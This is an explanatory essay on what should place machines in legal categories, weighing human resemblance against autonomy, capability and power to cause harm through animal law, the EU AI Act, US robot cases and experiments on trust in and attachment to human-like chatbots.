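# Human Resemblance or Autonomy: What Legal Categories of Machines Should Turn On

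## What is a legal category of machine, and what can it be based on?

Lawmakers who write rules for robots and AI systems have to say which machines the rules cover. They do this with legal categories, which are classes of things defined in law, with particular rights, duties or bans attached to them. "Motor vehicle" is an old example. If a new kind of electric scooter counts as a motor vehicle, its rider may need a licence, insurance and a number plate; otherwise the rider may need none of these. Recent examples are "high-risk AI system" and "companion chatbot", a conversational AI system that can sustain a social or emotional relationship with a user.

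People disagree about what should put a machine into a legal category. Some laws and proposals classify machines by how human they seem, and others by how independently they act, what they can do, or how much damage they could cause. The category can determine who pays when a machine hurts someone, what its maker must do before selling it, and what users are told about it.

### How a trigger stands in for danger

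The law on dangerous animals is a short example of how a legal category works. In England and Wales, the *Animals Act 1971* makes the keeper of an animal from a "dangerous species" strictly liable for any damage it does, meaning liable without proof that anyone was careless. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands, and if its fully grown members are normally likely either to do severe damage unless restrained or to do severe damage if they do any. The keeper has a few defences, for instance that the victim was wholly at fault or had accepted the risk.

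The feature that puts a thing into a category is its trigger. For animals the trigger is the species, which serves as a proxy for how dangerous the particular animal was before it attacked, something a court cannot observe directly. The law classes an elderly tiger as dangerous even if it has lived peacefully in a barn for fifteen years, but it does not class a bad-tempered Alsatian that way, so anyone the dog bites has a harder case under the Act. That person must show that the dog was likely to do this kind of damage or that such damage was likely to be severe, that the likelihood came from traits unusual in dogs (or usual only at certain times), and that the keeper knew about those traits. A zoologist's answer more or less settles the tiger case, while in the dog's case the court has to work out what the animal was like and what its keeper knew.

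The trigger saves effort and lets the keeper know his legal position in advance, but it will sometimes be wrong about the animal in front of the court.

### Four questions that a category can answer

The tiger raises several legal questions at once, and different rules answer them.

One kind of legal category is status, which determines whether the law treats something as a person or a thing. A legal person is an entity, human or not, that can hold rights and duties and be sued in its own name. A company is a legal person, but a tiger is not, so someone injured by a tiger sues its keeper. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would have made some machines legal persons.

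Liability rules determine who pays after harm and what must be proved. When a machine causes the harm, those who might have to pay are usually its maker, owner and operator, and proof of carelessness may or may not be required.

Safety duties apply before anything has gone wrong. People in Britain need a licence to keep a dangerous wild animal. The maker of a machine may likewise have to test it, document it, and sometimes submit it to an outside inspector before selling it.

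Disclosure concerns what the maker or operator of a machine must tell the people who deal with it. People can recognize a tiger without being told what it is, but they may not know whether a friendly voice on the telephone belongs to a person or a machine.

Lawmakers can use different categories of machine for liability, safety certification, disclosure and legal personality. British law, for example, classifies tigers for liability in one statute and for licensing in another. A criterion that works well for disclosure may work badly for liability. It is easy to confuse these purposes when classifying machines, but a robot that needs a safety certificate does not necessarily need its own legal personality, and a chatbot that should identify itself is not necessarily dangerous.

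### Four features, and machines that pull them apart

Four features of machines compete for the job of trigger.

Human resemblance means features of body, voice, language or behaviour, also called anthropomorphic features, that make people respond to a machine as they would to a person. The definition depends on how people respond, so a machine does not need a body to qualify. For example, a text-only chatbot that asks how yesterday's job interview went has a good deal of human resemblance. People disagree about whether human resemblance should carry legal weight, and critics use the term "android fallacy" for cases where a robot's human form misleads people about what kind of thing it is.

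Autonomy is the degree to which a machine chooses and carries out actions without a human deciding each one. Capability is what a machine can do, whether or not it acts alone. Power to cause harm is how much damage a machine can do given its force, speed, access to money or computer systems, and influence over users.

It matters which of the four a law uses, because a machine can rank high on one and low on another. A humanoid greeter in a hotel lobby, with a silicone face and a recorded voice, closely resembles a person but makes no decisions. It plays one of six welcome messages when a sensor registers a guest. A robot vacuum cleaner looks nothing like a person, yet it maps the flat, picks its own route and drives back to its charger unsupervised. It is also nearly harmless. A remotely driven excavator has no autonomy, because an operator controls every movement of the arm with joysticks,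 but it can kill a bystander with one swing.

Capability and power to cause harm also separate, a little less visibly. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, points out that an industrial robot and a vending machine can both physically manipulate their surroundings, though the risks are very different. Schuett also compares two virtual assistants, one that reminds its owner of friends' birthdays and one that can buy things. The two could have the same voice and the same manners; what distinguishes them is access to money. (Schuett counts the ability to make decisions without human involvement as one capability among others. It is clearer to keep autonomy apart, because the excavator has a great deal of capability and no autonomy.)

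Of the four, power to cause harm is the closest to the purpose of safety law, but it cannot be determined by inspecting the machine alone because it depends on where the machine works and who is nearby. An excavator can cause more harm beside a school than in an empty quarry. A rule based on power to cause harm therefore also needs a measurable trigger, such as the mass of an arm, a top speed or a spending limit.

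### How to test a trigger

Any trigger will leave out some dangerous machines and take in some harmless ones. Schuett calls these mistakes under-inclusiveness and over-inclusiveness, and measures both against the purpose of the rule. The hotel greeter should not fall under a rule about crushing injuries, but it may belong under a rule against passing machines off as people.

One real legal category based on appearance is the XL Bully, a large, muscular type of dog that the British government moved to ban in 2023 after a rise in serious attacks and deaths. Under *Applying the XL Bully breed type conformation standard* (2023), guidance from Defra, the environment department, a dog is of the banned type, regardless of its breed name or DNA, if it has a substantial number of listed physical features. These include a blocky head, heavy muscles and, for an adult male, a height of at least 51 centimetres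 at the top of the shoulders.

That trigger is an informative but imperfect stand-in for danger. Skeptic's *American Bully XL Attacks and the Campaign That Banned the Breed*, an article that favours the ban, attributes five of the UK's nine deaths from dog attacks in 2023 to American Bullies, the wider group that includes the XL. That is a strong signal for one group in a country with millions of dogs, but the trigger would still have missed the dogs responsible for at least four deaths. After the ban, owners also gave up 848 dogs, which vets put down without assessing whether they were dangerous, according to police figures in The Independent's *Number of dog attacks rose after XL Bully ban*.

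Nobody knows, or can find out, how many of the 848 were false alarms. *XL Bullies and the Dangerous Dogs Act*, a 2025 report by the Animal Sentience Committee, which reviews British policy for its effects on animal welfare, found that there are no robust statistics on bite rates across breeds, partly because nobody has to report a bite. The government also didn't know how large its category was. It estimated that there were 10,000 XL Bullies, but owners registered more than 50,000, a number probably swelled by Defra's advice that owners in doubt should comply. Anyone who proposes a trigger for robots should expect the same difficulty, because without a record of which machines hurt people, and how, the rates of misses and false alarms are guesses.

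There is also a trade-off between misses and false alarms. Lowering the height limit to 45 centimetres would bring more of the dogs that bite into the category, along with many more that never will. Adding conditions has the opposite effect. Schuett prefers definitions that combine several elements, and gives the example of a rule for facial recognition systems that are used in law enforcement and rely on a particular training method. Each extra condition removes some false alarms but also creates another way for a dangerous system to fall outside the category.

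Officials should also be able to check whether a machine meets the trigger for a legal category, as they can check a 51-centimetre threshold with a tape measure. Schuett asks that a legal definition be precise, so that it is clear whether a case falls inside it, and practicable, so that someone can decide with little effort from the information they typically have. A definition of AI based on the Turing test, which a machine passes if its conversation is indistinguishable from a human's, works badly because courts could not run the test in every case, and it would exclude self-driving cars, which do not converse.

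A legal category should also be hard for makers to evade, though Schuett's list does not include this requirement. Newcastle-under-Lyme Borough Council's *Dangerous and banned dogs* page tells owners that a dog below the height limit is not an XL Bully type, so a breeder can avoid the category by producing 50-centimetre males with the same jaws. Similarly, a robot maker faced with a rule about human-looking faces could quickly fit a blank visor and leave the motors unchanged. A rule about the force of the arm is harder to evade, because the maker would have to build a weaker arm, which is what the lawmaker wanted.

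### How the EU AI Act sorts systems

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts systems by risk, and judges risk mostly by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels. The highest covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. The second covers high-risk systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for listed uses such as scoring exams, sorting CVs or assessing credit. The third covers systems subject only to transparency duties, and the fourth covers the large remainder, which pose minimal or no risk. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, and the ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, since 2 December 2026. The disclosure duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI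 Act*. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deferred them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The same regulation largely removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, and the Commission must now write matching requirements into the EU's separate machinery rules.

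The four features play a small part in this scheme. Autonomy appears in the Act's definition of an AI system, which must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6* page. This helps determine whether software falls under the Act, but more autonomy does not by itself move a system to a higher level. Schuett, writing about the 2021 draft, called the term AI an "empty shell" and said the substance was in the annexes, which list techniques and uses.

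Human resemblance affects a provider's duties indirectly under the EU AI Act. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, a provider (the company that develops a system or puts its name on it) must design any AI system meant to interact directly with people so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The better a machine passes for human, the less its provider can rely on that exception. But the duty covers only systems built for a genuine two-way exchange, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The maker of the silicone greeter with its six recordings therefore probably doesn't have to notify hotel guests, while the maker of a plain text chatbot may well have to notify its users.

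A category based on use can be dodged, because the maker has a large say in what the use is. Under the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification starts from the intended purpose "as specified by the provider". Regulation 2026/1744 gave intended purpose more weight. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, and a component intended solely for convenience or better performance has none. However, a component also counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property, whatever purpose the maker states.

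A provider can decide that its system is not high-risk even if its use is listed, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the provider must document that assessment before the system goes on sale, register the system, and give the assessment to national authorities if they ask for it. A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people.

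## Should the law care whether a machine resembles a person?

Neil Richards, a law professor, and William Smart, a roboticist, coined the term "android fallacy" in their essay *How Should the Law Think About Robots?* They presented it in 2012 at We Robot, a conference on robots and law, and published it in 2016. The fallacy is the idea that robots are "just like people", and that a humanoid robot therefore differs from other robots in a way that should matter to lawyers. Richards and Smart want lawmakers to reject this idea and give robots that do the same job the same legal treatment, even if only one looks human.

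### Metaphors and tools

Their argument starts from how lawyers reason about anything new. A judge compares the new thing with something familiar, and the choice of comparison often decides the case. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, gives an American example in *Robots as Legal Metaphors* (2016). The Department of Justice argued that an email is like a postcard, which anyone along the delivery route can read, and not like a sealed letter. Some courts agreed, and so gave email less protection against government searches.

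Calo also describes an experiment in which Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave 485 people an account of rising crime in an imaginary city. The account described crime as either a virus infecting the city or a wild beast preying on it. People who read the virus version recommended more enforcement rather than social reform 56% of the time, compared with 74% for the beast version. The participants weren't deciding a lawsuit, but the 18-point gap between the two metaphors makes it plausible that talking about a robot as a person could also change legal outcomes.

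Richards and Smart also argue that "robots are, and for many years will remain, tools," in a passage that Michael Froomkin, the law professor who organized the conference, quotes in *On Robot & AI Personhood* (2022). They put robots in the same class as hammers, power drills and car brakes.

*How Should the Law Think About Robots?* accepts that robots do not seem like hammers to the people around them. In an extract on Slashdot, it complains that even researchers call cameras "eyes" and describe robots as "scared" of obstacles. Smart explained one cause of this in his 2012 talk, according to Open Rights Group's *A really fancy hammer with a gun*. People expect a machine to respond in the same way to the same input, but a robot's sensors register differences that people miss, such as half a degree of temperature or a slight change in the light. Suppose a delivery robot takes the left corridor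 on Monday and the right one on Tuesday. The receptionist sees no change in the building, so the robot seems to have made up its own mind. But the sun had moved, which changed the sensor reading, and the program would have responded to that reading in the same way on Monday.

Richards and Smart worry about what people do with that impression. Herbert Burkert, who reviewed the essay for Jotwell in 2014, explains that the more human a robot looks and acts, the more readily people will credit it with free will, and the more responsibility will shift away from its designers. The fallacy can also affect legal status. Froomkin knows of only one possible exception to the rule that robots are property everywhere. In 2017 Saudi Arabia gave "citizenship" to Sophia, a humanoid robot used to market the company that built it. Froomkin considers this a publicity stunt, and a government would probably not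 have chosen a machine that looked nothing like a person for it.

But comparing machines to tools can mislead people too. Calo reports that the US Food and Drug Administration likened surgical robots to laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, which sped up their approval. Incident reports since then indicate that robotic surgery can go wrong in ways that keyhole surgery generally does not. By comparing the robots to a familiar tool, rather than to a person, officials may have overlooked the ways in which they were new.

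### Calo's three features

In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), Calo identifies three qualities that set robotics apart from earlier technologies, especially the internet, and that will trouble lawyers.

Embodiment lets a robot's software act directly on the physical world. This matters in the United States because courts there have limited compensation for purely economic losses, such as the data someone loses when a computer freezes, but that limit does not apply to physical injuries.

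Emergence means that a robot accomplishes tasks, and sometimes causes accidents, in ways that nobody anticipated. A victim who has to prove that the maker should have foreseen the accident may struggle to do so. Emergence overlaps with autonomy, but a simple machine can act alone for years without doing anything unexpected.

Social valence is the tendency of people to respond to robots as social actors, and it brings resemblance into the law. Calo thinks robots provoke this response more than any earlier technology, and mentions soldiers who risked their own safety to save military robots. *The Path of Robotics Law* (Balkin, 2015), a reply to Calo, lists the consequences he draws: people blame a human-like robot for harm when they might otherwise blame the person using it, they feel more closely watched when a robot is present, and they may suffer a distinctive kind of grief when they lose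 a robotic companion.

In Calo's most technical legal example, a vandal attacks a robot and accidentally injures a bystander. Under the doctrine of transferred intent, someone who swings at one person and hits another is as guilty as if he had aimed at the second. In criminal law, intent does not normally transfer from property to people, so a vandal who swings at a wall and hits a passer-by has not committed an intentional assault. Calo suggests that courts could arguably transfer the intent if the property was an anthropomorphic robot. The robot would still be property with no claim of its own, but its human form would be evidence that the vandal was willing to attack something that looks like a person.

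### Balkin's reply

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, agrees with much of this but denies that robots, or any other technology, have "essential qualities" from which lawyers can derive rules. What seems essential about a technology depends on how people use it at the time. Balkin points out that in the 1980s people might have said a mobile phone was essentially for making calls away from home, but by 2015 calls were a minor use of it. Physical injury looks like a defining problem of robotics only because American judges had already chosen to limit liability for economic loss. Under different tort rules, a trading algorithm that upset the securities markets would look just as important.

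Balkin is similarly sceptical about human form. People respond socially to machines that interact with them, and a body alone does not produce that response, since people do not talk to toasters. They may treat the machine as an animal rather than a person, as elderly patients do when they pet a robotic seal. The machine does not need a body either, and Balkin's example is the film *Her* (2013), in which a man falls in love with an operating system. People have associated humanity with speech far more than with movement, so a talking program may provoke a stronger response than a walking machine.

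Balkin also thinks people usually know that a robot is not alive, but let it stand in for a human or an animal in certain ways, much as a substitute teacher stands in for the regular one without getting the same respect or pension. Balkin calls this the substitution effect, and describes robots as "special-purpose human beings". The substitution is partial and often self-serving. The same person may treat a robot as a companion in the evening and as a thing to throw away when the lease ends. Balkin concludes that anyone who deals with a robot is really dealing with the people who deployed it, whether or not they realize it, and that the law should divide rights and duties among those people.

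Fossa (2018), in *Legal Fictions and the Essence of Robots*, treats this as a dispute between two methods. Essentialists first work out what a robot is and can do, and then fit the law to the answer. Pragmatists ask what the law is for and choose whatever rule serves that purpose, even a legal fiction. Fossa counts Richards and Smart as essentialists alongside Calo, although they disagree with him about resemblance. Their own wording gives this some support, since they write that robots are "no different in essence" from a hammer.

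Fossa doubts that pragmatists follow their own method. Balkin and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson both say the law need not decide what robots are, yet both describe robots as a kind of tool and recommend rules that suit tools. Fossa concedes that this is only a correlation. The objection is still fair, because a pragmatist who thought some robots had interests of their own would presumably weigh the purposes of the law differently.

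Pragmatism does not by itself settle whether resemblance matters. In *Servers and Waiters*, Cofone (2018) follows Balkin in arguing that legal categories should track how a technology affects relationships between people, and concludes from this that social valence should count. Cofone places machines on a continuum from tool to person, so that lawyers can compare each one with something the law already covers, such as an animal, a child or a corporation. A machine's place on the continuum depends on its emergence and social valence, but not on its embodiment. That may suit Cofone's question of who should be responsible for what a machine does. It would be a poor basis for safety duties, because an inspector who ignored embodiment would have no reason to inspect an excavator more closely than a chatbot.

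### Protecting robots for the sake of people

Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, made the best-known proposal for giving legal weight to how people respond to robots. In her essay *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, published in the same 2016 book as Richards and Smart's, she observes that people relate to robots much as they relate to animals, even when they know they are dealing with a machine. In one of her examples, people described it as "cruel" to send a six-legged landmine-clearing robot back to work after it had lost a leg or two.

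Froomkin gives two reasons why lawmakers might ban the beating or "torture" of lifelike robots: it offends people, and lawmakers may fear that those who do it will acquire habits that carry over to people and animals. Neither reason assumes that the robot suffers. Froomkin treats the second as a strong ground for a ban if researchers find that abusing lifelike robots makes people more likely to abuse others. Without such evidence, the ban rests on offence alone, which is a much weaker reason for telling people what they may do with their own property.

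The proposal would matter mainly to owners, since ordinary property law already protects a robot from strangers. Froomkin argues that if even the owner must not harm the robot, it makes sense to say that the robot has a right, because in the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's scheme, anyone who is owed a duty has a corresponding right. Froomkin adds that Hohfeld would probably have considered it a category error to say that property has rights. The duty can also be explained without giving the robot a right. An owner may have a duty to preserve a historic building, and nobody concludes that the building has rights. A duty not to torture robots could likewise be one that owners owe to the public.

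According to *Robotics Through Science Fiction*, Darling's later book, *The New Breed*, compares robots to animals instead of treating them as people or tools. The animal comparison suits her argument better than a focus on human resemblance would. If the danger is that cruelty becomes a habit, a robot puppy that whimpers when kicked is at least as good a candidate for protection as a silent android.

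### Older American cases

American judges were ruling on robots long before this debate. *Robots in American Law* (Calo, 2016) presents nine case studies from half a century of decisions, several of which depended on whether a machine resembled a person.

The earliest case, *Marx v. United States* (US Customs Court, 1958), concerned the import duty on a wind-up toy called a "Mechanical Walking Robot". Customs had charged 50% of its value, the general rate for wind-up toys. The importers argued for the 35% rate on metal "figures or images of animate objects", but lost. According to Calo's Slate article *What the History of Robotics Law Says About Its Future* (2016), the court distinguished between a robot, which represents a human being, and the toy, which represents only a robot.

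The same court went further in 1971, in *Lewis Galoob Co. v. United States*, which concerned a toy robot with a human face. The judge held that facial features could not turn a figure of an inanimate thing into a figure of an animate one. This is close to the warning against the android fallacy, which Richards and Smart named some forty years later. But the tariff rate depended on what the toy represented, not on whether it was alive. A tin soldier, also lifeless, would presumably have qualified for the lower rate.

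A later customs dispute shows how hard it is to define human form in law. Customs had classed a range of Marvel action figures as dolls, a heading for figures that represent only human beings. According to LexPlug's *Toy Biz, Inc. v. United States*, the Court of International Trade ruled in 2003 that figures with non-human features were toys instead. The features at issue included Wolverine's claws and Storm's mane-like hair. If a law covered only robots with human form, a manufacturer could similarly avoid it by adding a small non-human feature, such as antennae.

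In *Comptroller of Treasury v. Family Entertainment Centers of Essex, Inc* (1987), the Court of Special Appeals of Maryland relied on something closer to autonomy than to human likeness. The state's tax on admissions and amusements covered food sold where there was "furnished a performance". Officials had demanded unpaid tax from the owners of three Chuck E. Cheese restaurants, where life-size mechanical puppets sang and danced, and had refused refunds to the owner of a fourth restaurant, Gadgets. The court ruled that the puppets did not perform, because a robot lacks the necessary spontaneity, and likened them to an "embellished jukebox", as Atlas Obscura reports. In a 2016 talk summarized by the Strauss Center, Calo objected that judges still picture robots this way although newer machines can surprise people. A modern restaurant robot that improvised jokes about the customers might well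 count as a performer under the Maryland test, whatever it looked like.

Resemblance mattered in two cases about celebrities. The game-show hostess Vanna White sued Samsung over an advertisement that showed a robot version of her, and in the early 1990s a federal appeals court let the suit go forward. A dissenting judge wrote of White and the robot, "No one could reasonably confuse the two." A few years later, the same court considered a similar claim by two actors from the television comedy *Cheers* over animatronic copies of their characters in a chain of bars. One judge wrote a dissent arguing that the court should rehear that case.

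White objected that Samsung had used her likeness to sell its products without paying her. Her complaint did not depend on anyone mistaking the robot for a person. The dissent is right that nobody would, but the resemblance may still have harmed her.

In a 1989 shipwreck case, *Columbus-America Discovery Group v. S.S. Central America*, the court did not rely on resemblance. Salvors usually gained exclusive rights to a wreck by diving to it or raising it, but only unmanned submarines could reach this one, which held gold from the California Gold Rush. The court accepted their use as possession at a distance, or "telepossession". The submarines looked nothing like divers, but what mattered was that they did divers' work, which Balkin would call substitution.

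Calo found that judges also use "robot" as a figure of speech for someone who looks and acts like a person but has no discretion. In *Frye v. Baskin* (1950), a Missouri court excused a young woman who could not drive and crashed a car while following a young man's instructions, because it saw her as only his "robot". This view is roughly the opposite of the android fallacy. A judge who holds it will not think a humanoid robot has free will, but may wrongly assume that its maker could predict everything it did.

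### Resemblance as evidence and as a cause

The android fallacy is the mistake of inferring from a face that there is a mind behind it, or a being that can hold rights and answer for its acts. Richards and Smart are right that this does not follow, because a manufacturer can put the same face on a sophisticated robot or a shop dummy. This seems decisive for legal status. Chesterman (2024), in *I, Robot?*, distinguishes two reasons for making something a legal person, one practical, as with companies, and the other based on what the thing inherently is, as with human beings, and finds that neither justifies legal personality for today's robots. Human appearance supports neither reason, since companies have no faces and a face reveals nothing about inner life.

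A false belief can still do damage. A rule against selling detergent in capsules that look like sweets would rest on what children do with the capsules, and the fact that detergent is not food would be no objection to it. Similarly, lawmakers could decide that a warm voice and a sympathetic face lead some people to hand over money or secrets that they would never type into a form, and put duties on the company that chose them. Such a rule would still treat the machine as a tool. It would also rely on a premise that Richards and Smart need for their own argument, which is that human likeness affects people. Without that effect, lawmakers would not commit the android fallacy, and designers would not escape blame because of it.

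Richards and Smart's best reply is that human form would be a poor trigger for legal rules. The robotic seal, the landmine robot and the bodiless voice in *Her* all provoke strong responses, and a rule for humanoids would miss all of them while covering a motorised mannequin. This is a good argument against a category of "humanoid robots", but a weaker one against a trigger that includes voice, language and behaviour. They could add that general law already deals with most of the harm, because a company that uses a robot to lie to customers commits fraud whatever the robot looks like. But fraud requires a false statement. If Balkin and Darling are right that people respond socially to machines they know to be machines, a company could profit from a lonely customer's attachment without lying.

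Fossa also worries that, because legal concepts influence how people see things, a law that singles out human-like machines could lead the public to regard them as something like persons. The worry is serious for any rule that grants rights to robots, including the one Darling proposes. It is much weaker for a duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine, because disclosure counteracts that impression.

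Later writers have not settled the matter. Woodrow Barfield, Yueh-Hsuan Weng and Ugo Pagallo edited the handbook in which Chesterman's chapter appears. Their *Introduction to the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction* (2024) describes robots that run on AI, are expressive and humanoid, and lead users to treat them as human. They argue that these robots are beginning to pose "unique challenges" to courts and legislators. They emphasize interaction between people and robots, so their view is compatible with Chesterman's doubts about personhood. But they list the four features together, and such robots might pose these challenges because of their AI and expressiveness, with the humanoid body adding little.

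To show that human resemblance matters separately from what a machine does, a study would have to compare machines that do the same things and differ only in how human they seem. It would also have to find that people treat the more human one differently, in a way that harms them or others. Froomkin asked for this kind of evidence about the abuse of robots, and the same test applies to misplaced trust and blame.

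## What does human likeness do to the people who deal with a machine?

### Trust and blame

The best-known experiment on this question comes close to comparing machines that differ only in how human they seem. *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) randomly assigned 100 people in a driving simulator to three groups. The first drove an ordinary car. The second had a car that could steer and control its own speed, and an experimenter explained from a script what it was about to do. The third had the same car, but the researchers named it Iris, gave it a female identity and played a version of the script in a recorded human voice.

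Trust scores were higher for the unnamed self-driving car than for the ordinary one (d = 0.93), and higher for Iris than for the unnamed self-driving car (d = 0.48). The statistic d is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups; by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The trust score combined drivers' answers to eight questions with the change in their heart rate and how startled they looked on video during a simulated crash. Iris's drivers did not report significantly more trust than drivers of the unnamed self-driving car, but they stayed calmer when another car hit them.

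Waytz and colleagues concluded that people trusted Iris because they credited it with a human-like mind. They measured this by asking how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. Those questions measure perceived competence at least as much as a human-like mind, so the result may partly mean that people trust a car they think drives well.

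The researchers also asked how much responsibility and punishment the car, its designers and its manufacturer deserved for the crash. Participants blamed the unnamed self-driving car much more than the ordinary one (d = 1.29), and blamed Iris less than the unnamed one (d = 0.44). Richards and Smart feared something like this, since participants put less blame on the makers of the more humanlike car. But the other driver had clearly caused the crash, so the lower blame was also the fairer judgment. The experiment did not include a crash caused by the car. If Iris had steered into a wall, its driver might have been angrier with it than with an unnamed car.

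Human likeness raises trust on average across many later studies. *Talking body* cites two meta-analyses, which pool earlier studies. One covered 78 studies of robots with about 6,000 participants, and the other 108 samples of people using robots, chatbots and other service agents. Both found that human likeness increased trust, and the effect was medium-sized in the robot studies. Individual experiments are less consistent. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, reports that several controlled experiments found no effect, or found one only under certain conditions. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie and Druga (2024) showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, some in human terms and some not, and found no overall difference in trust.

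One reason for the disagreement is that researchers use "anthropomorphism" for very different design changes. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* gave an automated system called SAM either a human avatar, chosen to look competent and trustworthy, or a picture of an eye. Participants rated the two as equally human-like. *Driving With Agents* (Cheng, Meng and colleagues, 2022) tested in-car assistants on 116 people and found that the effect of human-like design on trust depended on whether the assistant was physically present or only virtual.

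In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that a chatbot's competence raised people's trust more than its warmth did, but only its warmth significantly affected how human it seemed. They instructed the chatbot to show low, medium or high levels of warmth and competence, and 58 participants rated every combination on seven-point scales. Going from low to high warmth made the chatbot seem more human by 1.3 points and raised trust by 0.6. Going from low to high competence raised trust by 2.3 points and had no significant effect on how human the chatbot seemed. The participants were mostly students and their conversations were short, but the difference between the effects of warmth and competence was large.

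That would explain why the largest experiment found no overall effect on trust. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, randomly gave 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States one of four versions of the same chatbot. They varied its presentation (a name, a human emoji, an informal tone, uneven reply speeds) and its sociability (warmth, empathy, follow-up questions). Users rated the version with both as more human than the version with neither, by 0.39 on a five-point scale, but no more competent or intelligent.

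Each participant then played a trust game with real rewards, deciding how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. The most and least human-like versions received practically the same amount (d = 0.002), and the sample was large enough to rule out even a small effect. People did send more messages to the human-like version (d = 0.25).

Human-like design raised self-reported trust among Brazilian participants, but Japanese participants reported less trust in the version with human-like presentation and low sociability. Each version had only about 100 users per country, and the researchers call these comparisons exploratory. The conversations lasted about four minutes and covered harmless topics such as food, so a patient asking a friendly chatbot about chest pain might respond differently.

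Blame can also change when a machine looks nothing like a human. In the simulations in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for identical accidents in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, they blamed the human drivers much more. The researchers attribute this pattern to people's beliefs about how capable self-driving cars are. That fits the 2014 simulator study, in which self-driving alone had a large effect.

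### Attachment and dependence

Besides users' trust in machines, researchers have measured whether people come to miss a chatbot, rely on it or see less of other people because of it.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an early large trial run at the MIT Media Lab with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some used text, some a neutral voice, and some an "engaging" voice with more expressive intonation and more emotional content.

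With time spent held constant, users of either voice ended up slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users. The regression coefficients were −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one, on a scale from 1 to 5. Fang and colleagues conclude that a more human-like design does not necessarily lead to worse outcomes.

There are two reasons to read that conclusion narrowly. First, people chose to spend 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, compared with 4.4 with text, and longer use was associated with more dependence. An analysis that holds time constant leaves out any harm the voice does by keeping people talking. Second, the text version's language was hardly less human than that of the voice versions. An automated count classed 47% of its messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. The trial is therefore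 better evidence about the effects of sound than about those of emotional language.

Heavy users were also lonelier and saw less of other people, but the trial did not assign them to heavy use, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it cannot show how people would have fared after four weeks without one.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied a model's language with a steering vector. This is a direction in a model's internal activity that researchers can add or subtract to strengthen or weaken a trait. The trait here was "relationship-seeking", which included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of caring about the user. They made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to intensely warm, and 2,028 British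 adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

Warm versions of the AI raised separation distress, the sadness people felt when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale compared with cold versions. They also raised users' reliance on the AI by 2.7 points and their sense that it understood them by 10, and moved users 14 points towards seeing it as a friend rather than a tool. Users did not find the warm versions more helpful. After a month, emotional and social health were the same in both groups.

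The warm versions also became less appealing over time. People found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more in the twentieth, while separation distress grew. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the difference between wanting a thing and liking it. Over the month, 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 given a warm model instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the warm model also discusses personal and emotional topics.

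Attachment peaked at a moderate level of human likeness and was lower at the maximum, perhaps because the simulated emotion became off-putting. Typical models released in 2025 were a little below that peak. The comparison was with deliberately cold models, so it probably overstates what would happen if companies merely toned their products down. Four weeks is also a short time for a dependency to develop.

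*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had one group chat with a companion chatbot for ten minutes a day and another play word games. After 21 days, it found no overall difference between the groups in loneliness or in relations with family and friends, though the chatbot's effects on users' social lives appeared to depend on how human they thought it was. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that the trial had 183 participants and that the word games proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

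A machine may also affect people's social lives even if it isn't designed as a companion. Kraut and Yang (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. Most had used the assistants mainly for productivity. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly (β = −0.10), and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI. A plausible explanation is that someone who asks a chatbot how to fix a spreadsheet no longer asks a colleague.

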